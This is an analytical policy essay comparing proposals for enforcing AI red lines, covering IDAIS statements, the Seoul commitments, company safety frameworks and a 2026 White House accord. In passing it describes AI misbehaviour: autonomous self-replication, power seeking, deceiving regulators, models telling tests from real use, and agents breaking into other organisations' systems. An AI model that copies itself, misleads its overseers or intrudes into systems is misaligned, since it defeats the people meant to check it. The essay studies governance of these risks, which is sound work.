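# How AI red lines would be enforced: Chinese and Western proposals compared

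## What an AI red line is and what enforcing one takes

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or be able to do, that holds without exception. Prominent Chinese and Western scientists have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025. Its organisers describe red lines as bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to arms control treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban certain things outright. Most safety regulation instead accepts some risk and requires companies to keep it low.

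A red line can apply to how people use an AI system or to the system itself. A ban on AI mass surveillance applies to users such as the police, even though the software could do the job. A ban on help with biological weapons applies to the system's design, because the system has to refuse anyone who asks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, draws this distinction, which matters for enforcement. An authority can catch a forbidden use when it happens, but a forbidden capability has to be found before release, and the developer is usually the only one in a position to look for it.

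*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that when these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit certain uses, while the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities. Negotiators would find little national practice to copy for the gravest risks.

### Early-warning thresholds

A red line alone is not enough, because the harm may be irreversible by the time a system has crossed it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Venice, therefore adds early-warning thresholds. These are measured levels of capability, below the red line, that trigger stricter checks. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a Chinese proposal, describes the same kind of threshold in very similar wording and calls it a "yellow line". Systems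 below the yellow line get basic testing, and those above it need more rigorous assurance.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, turned the two lines into three zones in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. The yellow zone requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and the red zone requires suspending development, deployment or both. The laboratory tested 18 Chinese, American and French models and put none in the red zone. For most of them, however, it could not rule out the yellow zone on biological and chemical risks. The models all date from before mid-July 2025, so we can infer little about current systems from the ratings.

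A developer is allowed to cross an early-warning threshold but not a red line. After crossing a threshold, it must do more testing, add safeguards or file a report, depending on the scheme. Either limit becomes a tripwire once the parties agree in advance that a named person or body must act when a system reaches it.

### Autonomous replication and weapons uplift

Two limits recur in Chinese and Western texts. Both appear in the World Economic Forum's list (2025) and in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

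Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself to other computers without human approval. For its tests, Shanghai AI Laboratory required a complete working copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), application code and software environment on another machine, made without human supervision. This is fairly easy to check because the copy either runs or does not. IDAIS and others include self-improvement in the same red line, but a limit on self-improvement is harder to define. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed session in London in December 2025, where experts pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any cut-off will look arbitrary.

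Weapons uplift means a substantial increase, due to an AI system, in someone's ability to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers measure uplift by having one group attempt a task with the model and another without it, then comparing the results. It is hard to decide how large a difference counts as substantial. Jackson and colleagues complain that phrases like "meaningful uplift" name the right danger but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. They also expect the real-world baseline of attacks made without AI to disappear as AI spreads into ordinary work. Studies with recruited volunteers may then become the only way to estimate the difference.

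### Five steps of enforcement

People use "enforcement" to mean several tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, covers ways of detecting violations and leaves responses to them out of scope. If enforcement includes both detection and response, it takes five steps: stating the red line in measurable terms, finding out whether a system is near or over it, judging the evidence, imposing a consequence, and informing others.

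Stating the limit means turning "no substantial help with weapons" into a test with a pass mark. Developers currently do much of this themselves, and they do not all draw the line in the same place. One company's framework, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Suppose a model doubles a chemist's odds of making a nerve agent, but the chemist had some chance without it. That plausibly crosses the scientists' line, which is a substantial increase, but not the company's. A national authority could set one figure for all its developers, and states acting together could set one for everybody. California's SB 53 contains figures, which Jackson and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but they describe a catastrophe, and somebody still has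 to connect a test score to it. Precision also has a drawback, according to an interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), who said of runaway self-improvement, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the actual worry.

The developer can most easily find out how close a system is to a red line, because it has the model, the staff and the time before release. But it is then assessing its own work, and *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, on a monitoring platform built by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, notes that developers' self-assessments lack standardisation and independent verification. A national testing institute, a state-backed body that evaluates advanced models, can run its own tests if the developer grants access or a law compels it. Other states could send an international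 team; the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* propose a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so any of these testers could miss a dangerous capability.

A test score alone does not show how much harm a system could do, because harm also depends on who the attackers are and how good the defences are. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Someone, such as the developer's management, a regulator or an international panel of experts, has to weigh the score together with the safeguards and the gaps in the testing. The scientists in Venice wanted developers to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system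 is safe enough for a stated use.

The burden of proof determines whether a model can be released when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for weapons uplift. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. If the developer has to prove that its model is under the line, such a result blocks release until the safeguards themselves pass scrutiny, whereas release goes ahead if the authority has to prove that the model is over the line. The scientists put the burden on the developer. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* does too, citing the precedent of nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate extremely low failure probabilities before they switch a plant on. The same article concedes that the developers of many current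 language models "probably" cannot supply such proof. An opponent can fairly call the requirement a ban in practice. Its defenders would reply that the right level of safety depends on what the public needs, whether or not anyone yet knows how to reach it.

The consequence of crossing a red line depends on who enforces it. A developer can delay, restrict or abandon a release, and the company with the "uniquely enable" test promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. Unless a law makes such a promise binding, keeping it is up to the company's management. A national authority can refuse permission, fine the company or order a model off the market, and courts can enforce its decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes some intermediate arrangements, in which crossing a threshold obliges the company to run deeper evaluations or to notify its board or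 a regulator, who might hold a veto. Other states cannot send police into a foreign laboratory, but they can make trade or cooperation depend on compliance. The timing of a consequence matters more than its severity, because a fine cannot stop a system that has already copied itself beyond anyone's reach.

Critics doubt this step most. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. This objection seems stronger against a ban on certain research, which a small team might pursue quietly, than against a check on a few large companies before release. Experts convened by The Future Society worried that governments and companies will cite national security and the race with a rival to escape the limits, and that worry is harder to dismiss.

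Informing others is the last step in the list, but it can happen earlier. A developer can tell its regulator as soon as a test result looks bad, and the regulator can warn other developers. Governments can warn each other through an incident channel (an agreed line for reporting serious AI incidents) or through an international body that collects the reports. This step requires the least of a state, since the state can share information without giving foreigners any power over its companies.

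### From self-certification to inspection

Proposals for carrying out these steps use several administrative terms that are easy to confuse. To see how they differ, suppose a drug company wants to sell a new tablet.

| Procedure | What happens with the tablet | Who can prevent the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-certification | The company tests the tablet and declares it safe | The company alone |
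| Registration | The company enters the tablet in an official list | Nobody, but the authority knows the tablet exists |
| Filing | The company submits documents, and the authority can withhold acceptance | The authority, if sale depends on acceptance |
| Licensing | Selling is illegal until the authority gives permission | The authority |
| Audit | An independent examiner checks the company's records and claims against a standard | Whoever has the power to act on the findings |
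| Inspection | Officials enter the factory, look for themselves and take samples | The officials, if the law lets them close the line |

Real systems combine these approaches. Drug regulators license a new medicine based largely on the company's own trial data, and they also inspect factories. American makers of vitamin pills generally don't need approval before sale, which is close to self-certification.

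Filing (*bei'an*) works much like licensing where a service cannot open to the public until the authority accepts the filing. It is the term most likely to mislead a Western reader, because the Chinese word suggests a notice for the record. Audits differ from inspections in who conducts them, since a company often hires its own auditor, while an inspector has state authority.

Unlike a bad batch of medicine, a model can't be recalled once its weights are on the internet, so the procedures that come before release matter much more for AI.

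### The main actors

- The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading Chinese and Western scientists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell as the founders and counts five meetings from 2023 to 2026. IDAIS issues statements and has no legal power.
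- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and oversees the filing of public AI services.
- TC260 is a Chinese standards committee. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the risks it covers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
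- The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. It is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, inside the Department of Commerce, and tests models under agreements with developers.
- The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) are the civil-society groups that run the Global Call.

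### An invented case

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its own testers run an uplift study, asking volunteers with no laboratory training to plan a harmless procedure that stands in for making a biological weapon. Those with only a search engine get 20 percent of the steps right, and those with the model get 45 percent. The gain of 25 percentage points exceeds the early-warning threshold of 20 in the company's written policy.

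The model is therefore over the early-warning threshold for weapons uplift. The study cannot show whether it is also over the red line, because writing a plan falls far short of building a weapon. Better safeguards would take two months, and a competitor will release a similar model in one month. So far, a dozen employees have seen the result.

Who else, if anyone, must the company tell? Who decides whether 25 points is too much, or whether the safeguards are good enough? Who can stop the release if management wants to go ahead on the planned date?

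## Registration and market access in the scientists' statements of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, the scientists who founded IDAIS proposed that a developer should have to tell its government that a powerful model exists, and then convince a regulator that the model will stay within the red lines. They had convened the first dialogue that month at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Their statement, signed by nineteen people, came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

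The signatories recommended mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability. This would also cover open-source copies and models others build from them. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of developers' security and model safety. IDAIS (2023) called for the immediate termination of any system that crossed a red line, "including all copies".

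The shutdown rule depends on the register, because a government cannot order people to switch off copies if it doesn't know who has them. One order might be enough for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers. Enforcement is harder when thousands of people have downloaded a model, since those most likely to misuse it are the least likely to register. The scientists did not explain how to find unregistered copies. In 2023 they recommended that someone define red lines but did not list any themselves.

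The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly on who decides. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The Chinese text adds that they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which amounts to licensing. Stuart Russell seems to have read the English version the same way, saying that developers who cannot show that their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

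### The five red lines from Beijing

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The hosts were the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and the Beijing Academy of AI, a Chinese research institute. This time the scientists named five red lines and described the list as incomplete:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** Besides copying and improving itself, a system may not build a new one of similar or greater ability unless humans explicitly approve and help.
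- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** Besides weapons uplift, this line rules out any violation of the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

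The red line on deception protects the tests that regulators would use to check the others. The wording on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbids the ability itself, even if the system never uses it. The statement does not define "unduly" or "serious", and both terms need definitions.

### What a developer would have to register

In Beijing the scientists extended registration to training runs and made computing power a trigger for it, alongside capability. This lets a government act earlier, because a developer can estimate before training starts how many calculations it will take, while nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists.

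IDAIS gave no figure for the computing threshold. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues had suggested requiring a licence for any frontier model trained with more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations. They offered this figure only as an example and expected regulators to revise it as algorithms improve, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. A developer could also stay under a computing threshold by dividing a training run among several data centres or by adding tools to an existing model. To address the first method, Trager and colleagues proposed licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and making them report large training runs. A capability threshold would catch the second, but only after the tools had been added.

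China's existing filing duty applies to services for the public, so it would not by itself reveal a training run inside a laboratory.

The Beijing signatories wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", but they did not repeat Ditchley's explicit demand that every copy be shut down. Developers could meet their burden of proof with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These are very different standards, and the statement does not specify which one a regulator should require.

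### How the market-access condition would work

Registration is a national measure, and a government that fears losing an AI race may choose not to require it. The Beijing signatories therefore proposed, in a single sentence, that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its AI regulation meets a global standard, "as determined by an international audit". Trager, a political scientist at Oxford who signed the Beijing statement, had already worked out a detailed version with eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies.

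Suppose a country has a successful AI company and a weak regulator. The scheme would go roughly as follows.

1. States agree on a minimum standard. It might require a licence before any large training run.
2. Each state writes the standard into its own law and gives a regulator the staff and powers to apply it.
3. International auditors examine the regulator. They read the law and check whether officials enforce it, but they don't test models themselves.
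4. The auditors certify the country or refuse. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the research centre where several of the authors worked, a country can fail because its rules are too lax or because it doesn't enforce them.
5. Certified states use their own trade laws to keep out AI products from the country that failed. They may also stop selling it advanced chips.
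6. The country strengthens its regulator, passes a new audit and gets its trade back.

Step 5 penalizes every AI exporter in the country, including the careful ones, which gives them a reason to lobby for a stronger regulator at home. Trager and colleagues would go further and ban imports of any goods whose supply chain involves AI from an uncertified country. That could cover a car whose engineers used an uncertified model. The ban would be a powerful threat, but a customs officer cannot tell from the car which model the engineers used.

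States often agree to punish violators but then leave it to others to do so. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest that no country should get a certificate unless its own law already contains the trade restrictions. Punishment would then happen by default, and a government would have to make a political effort to avoid imposing it. They acknowledge that such an agreement is harder to launch. If one very large market left, others might follow.

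None of this would happen quickly enough to stop the developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco that plans to release its model in three weeks, and only its own government could do so. The threat of losing markets has to work years earlier, by persuading that government to set up a regulator with the power to block a release.

Under this arrangement, foreign auditors would examine the regulator and stay out of the laboratories, which is a clear attraction for both Beijing and Washington. Trager and colleagues describe the national agencies as a "firewall" for company secrets. The firewall is incomplete, because whoever sets a computing threshold needs some idea of how efficient the best secret algorithms have become. The scheme also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, whereas the Beijing red lines apply to every AI system.

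### The precedents in aviation and money laundering

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ban an airline, but national authorities can. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Chinese law recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and China therefore already judge foreign regulators against an international standard in aviation.

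A country that does badly in an audit can also get help. After ICAO raised a safety concern about the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials, and the country resolved the concern.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up to combat money laundering, is a closer match in some ways, because money crosses borders almost as easily as software. Its assessors review a country's laws and judge whether the authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes. Countries with weak controls go on a "grey" or "black" list.

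Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They admit that it is hard to measure whether money laundering itself has fallen. An AI auditor could likewise certify a country for its excellent paperwork and miss a dangerous model. The aviation figures measure actual harm, and they show that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a vast increase in passengers. But aircraft also became far more reliable in that time, so ICAO deserves only part of the credit.

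A bigger problem with both precedents is that they show countries with large markets pressuring smaller countries. The United States can do without the airlines of almost any country that fails an audit, but very few countries could do without American or Chinese technology. Trager and colleagues also concede that the great powers' interests largely align in aviation and nuclear power but diverge in AI.

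### Chip controls and free downloads

American restrictions on chips already weaken the bargain. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) mentions that by July 2024 Washington was trying to limit China's access to high-end chips, including hardware from U.S. allies. Semiconductors were still on the agenda when former officials and experts from both countries met in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

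Passing an international audit would not guarantee China access to export-controlled chips. Trager and colleagues write in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary for such exports but not sufficient, because other considerations seem to determine the current controls. The threat of exclusion from the rival country's market would also not deter a company that already cannot sell there.

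Chinese and American companies also compete for customers in the rest of the world. If the EU, Japan, India and Brazil all insisted on certification, developers in both countries would have a lot to lose, even if they never sold anything in each other's markets. Trager and colleagues allow for a small group of states to start this way and for others to join later. World Trade Organization rules would probably permit this, because they allow trade restrictions for safety or security that are not disguised protectionism. An agreed international standard would help to show that the restrictions were not protectionist.

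This reply has limits, because the countries in this group buy many of their models and cloud services from the companies they would be threatening to exclude. They would have to act together and accept retaliation. The threat looks credible against a medium-sized country that wants to export AI, but much less credible against the United States or China if either believed it was in a race for survival.

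Free downloads pose a different problem, because border controls cannot stop them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone in a certified country can have a copy within hours. A ban would keep the model out of banks, hospitals and other law-abiding businesses, but it would do little to stop somebody who wants help with a weapon and needs only one copy. A company that gives its model away may also care less about foreign sales.

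Defenders can answer that the market condition is meant to make governments control training and release while the model is still in one place, not to recover weights afterward. Trager and colleagues point out that creating an advanced model takes far more computing power than running one, so at that stage a regulator has only a few companies to watch. Even if the developer gives its model away, losing the certificate would still hurt the country's other exporters. This seems right as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. Trager and colleagues also warn that better algorithms may eventually let teams with older chips build harmful systems, which would leave too many developers to supervise this way. There is also no settled view on whether to restrict open models. In a panel covered the same month by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, participants in the Beijing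 dialogue debated whether open or closed models are safer.

Some later proposals replace the threat with a reward, and certify AI systems instead of countries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), for example, would extend to AI the existing networks through which countries recognise each other's certificates. Companies with certified systems would get into foreign markets more easily and avoid repeating the same checks in each one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, already scores countries on whether they belong to such networks and whether they have market-access arrangements for foreign AI services. Governments would find certification easier to accept because none of them has to punish another. But a voluntary certificate puts little pressure on a developer that doesn't want one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for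 certification, accepts that in other industries it mattered only where markets and policy backed it.

### Who signed, and how Chinese officials reacted

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Financial Times, in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, took the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement".

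The two accounts of a warm welcome are weak evidence, because the organisers had an incentive to report one and neither account names an official or specifies which parts of the statement were well received. A government can applaud international cooperation without committing to much. Letting foreigners audit the Cyberspace Administration of China would be a much larger step, and neither account indicates that anyone agreed to it.

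The Chinese signatories have gained influence since then. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who all signed in Beijing, now help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the Western testing institutes. The Carnegie Endowment traces the association partly to the work of Chinese scientists who took part in international discussions of AI risk.

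Chinese companies were better represented than Western ones among the signatories of the Beijing statement. IDAIS lists Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, along with the heads of two other Chinese technology companies, RealAI and AsiaInfo. The nearest Western equivalent is Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who founded a company called Oasis Labs. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, the companies whose models the red lines would have constrained most. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement six months later.

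## Companies certifying themselves, from the Seoul commitments to the White House accord

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier, is the only Chinese company on the list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which had no signatories in Beijing, also signed.

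The Seoul commitments are a form of self-certification. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the framework had to set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable and how it would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The UK government presented this as a promise for extreme cases.

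The developer whose uplift study showed a gain of 25 percentage points has passed its early-warning threshold of 20, but that only triggers more checks. The Seoul promise applies at a higher threshold, where the company considers the risk intolerable. If its framework sets that threshold at 40 points, the company can release the model without breaking the promise. A competitor that set it at 22 points could not release the same model without better safeguards.

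The Seoul commitments do not require anyone outside a company to check its compliance. The signatories agreed to explain whether outsiders take part in their risk assessments, but they did not have to include any. The main penalty for breaking the commitments was embarrassment. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

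At the summit, ministers from 27 countries, not including China, made a separate pledge that could have closed the gap between 22 and 40. They agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and to work out when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. The UK government's example was a model that could help someone with biological and chemical weapons, and *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* adds the ability to evade human oversight. The ministers expected to develop proposals over the following months, but the French summit of February 2025 ended without a shared threshold, so only the companies' own figures were available.

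### The Chinese counterparts

Most large Chinese developers made their promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the safety commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of Chinese ministries. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about how their models work. The 2024 text covers good practice but has no equivalent of the Seoul pledge to withhold a model, so a company could keep every promise and still release a very dangerous model.

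The alliance can ask its members about their progress, but it cannot forbid a release. Chinese regulators can forbid one under separate rules, whether or not the company has made a pledge.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, is closer to what companies promised in Seoul, because crossing its red line means suspending development, deployment or both. A developer that adopts the framework decides for itself whether its model has crossed the yellow or red line, as a Seoul signatory judges its own model.

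The laboratory's ratings of other developers' models are an exception, because an outsider compared the results with the lines. But the laboratory has no authority over OpenAI or DeepSeek, and no company has to respond to its ratings.

### How self-set limits move

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own framework for deciding what safeguards its models need. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, narrowed that pledge. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

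This would make a large difference to the hypothetical developer. Better safeguards would take two months, and a competitor will release a similar model in one. The old kind of pledge would require the company to wait if it judged its safeguards inadequate, but the new kind would let it go ahead because it has hardly any lead.

A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful one without stopping the dangerous capability from arriving. But the same argument applies to nearly every leading developer in a close race, which is when a pledge to pause matters most. Outsiders also can't easily tell how large a company's lead is, since much of the evidence consists of unreleased models.

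On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own framework. It left the threshold in place and began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI deserves some credit, even from critics of self-certification, for announcing an unwelcome result about its own flagship product. But the scientists in Beijing would probably not have accepted its remedy. Their red line on cyberattacks forbids the ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks alone, so a model with that ability would cross the line even if only a few testers could use it. OpenAI treats Critical as a level that calls for very strict safeguards. Neither reading is absurd, but a government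 that took "Critical" to mean the model would stay in the laboratory would have been wrong.

After their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses. These were also management decisions, and management could end the pauses.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean that the accord covers only machines cleverer than people.

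Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, sets out the four layers of control that the signatories endorsed:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
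- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent examiner assesses the same controls from outside.
- **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive the reports of everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Seoul commitments.

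The signatories accepted more checking than the Seoul companies did, agreeing to an outside auditor and to oversight by independent directors. But they promised less restraint, since none of the four layers requires a company to set a threshold or withhold a model. A company with excellent controls could find that its model gives substantial weapons uplift, report this to the board and still release the model with some added safeguards.

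The accord also covers only part of the red line on autonomous replication. A model that broke into another company's computers and copied itself there would clearly have entered a system in an unintended way. It is less clear whether the signatories would say the same of a model that copied itself between machines it was already allowed to use.

In the invented case, the internal team, the auditor and some directors would all hear about the 25 points, so the information would at least reach beyond a dozen employees. The directors could press management to wait two months for the safeguards. But the auditor reports to the board, and nobody would have to tell the government.

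### Promises without penalties

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it, though the signatories left open turning the four layers into law "over time".

A company that breaks its word could still end up in court. Arnold & Porter's lawyers describe several ways this might happen:

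1. A regulator or a private party could sue the company for deceptive practices, on the grounds that it told the public one thing and did another.
2. If investors can buy the company's shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission could treat the broken promise as a misstatement to them.
3. Customers could write the four layers into their contracts, so that skipping an audit becomes a breach of contract.
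4. A court could come to regard the layers as normal practice in the industry. A developer without them, even one that never signed, would then find it harder to claim that it had taken reasonable care.

The threat from investors may grow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic had drafted a prospectus for a public share sale that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company in that position has to be careful about its safety claims.

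Still, all of these cases would start after the promise was broken, and some only after someone had been hurt. Companies would also be punished for statements that turn out to be false, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A promise to "monitor biological risks" is much harder to break than a promise not to release a model that scores above 40. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch wrongdoers but, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency best known for pursuing companies that deceive consumers.

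California and New York have gone further and passed laws that hold some developers to their own published frameworks.

### What has happened under the accord

Trump said that day that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

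The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when task force members met representatives of all six. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the timetable that the White House published afterwards. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

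This is more than many voluntary agreements get in their first three months. A missed deadline would be easy to notice, at least where the company has to announce something. The order is odd, though, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. The White House statement gives no penalty for missing a deadline, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors.

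On the day of the meeting, the Justice Department announced related guidance for prosecutors on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) lists independent testing and continuous monitoring among the guidance's points of emphasis. The guidance creates no new offence. But prosecutors already consider a company's compliance when they decide whether to bring charges, so a developer that had skipped its audits might be more likely to face charges after an accident.

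### The case for letting companies certify themselves

Defenders of self-certification argue first that developers know their own models best. A developer's engineers know how they trained the model, what it failed at and which safeguards are fragile. Trump argued after the signing that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The American government could not easily match the engineers' knowledge at present. Its testing centre, CAISI, which has since changed its name to match the president's preferred terms, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also found that it had no permanent leader.

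That seems a good reason to have companies do much of the testing, but a weaker reason to let them make the final decision. Car makers also know their cars better than any official does, but the American government still crash-tests cars itself, publishes the results and sets the safety standards, according to the Associated Press. Congress could also increase a small budget.

Companies can also act faster than legislators. A developer can add a test for a new danger within weeks, whereas House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report on AI. But a company can loosen its limits just as quickly, as Anthropic's revision in February shows.

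The political argument is harder to answer. Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, and Trump opposes it. At Seoul, companies from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Europe accepted the same text. No group of governments including both Washington and Beijing had agreed on a common text on risk thresholds. If the realistic alternative in Washington is no national safeguards, an audit that a company arranges for itself is an improvement, but its supporters have to show that it doesn't also make a law less likely. Basu reports that on the same day, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

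### The case against

The company that writes the limit also judges whether its own product has crossed it, and it may lose billions of dollars if it decides that it has. That judgment can go wrong even if nobody lies, because many uplift studies are inconclusive and a team under pressure to release can honestly pick the more convenient interpretation.

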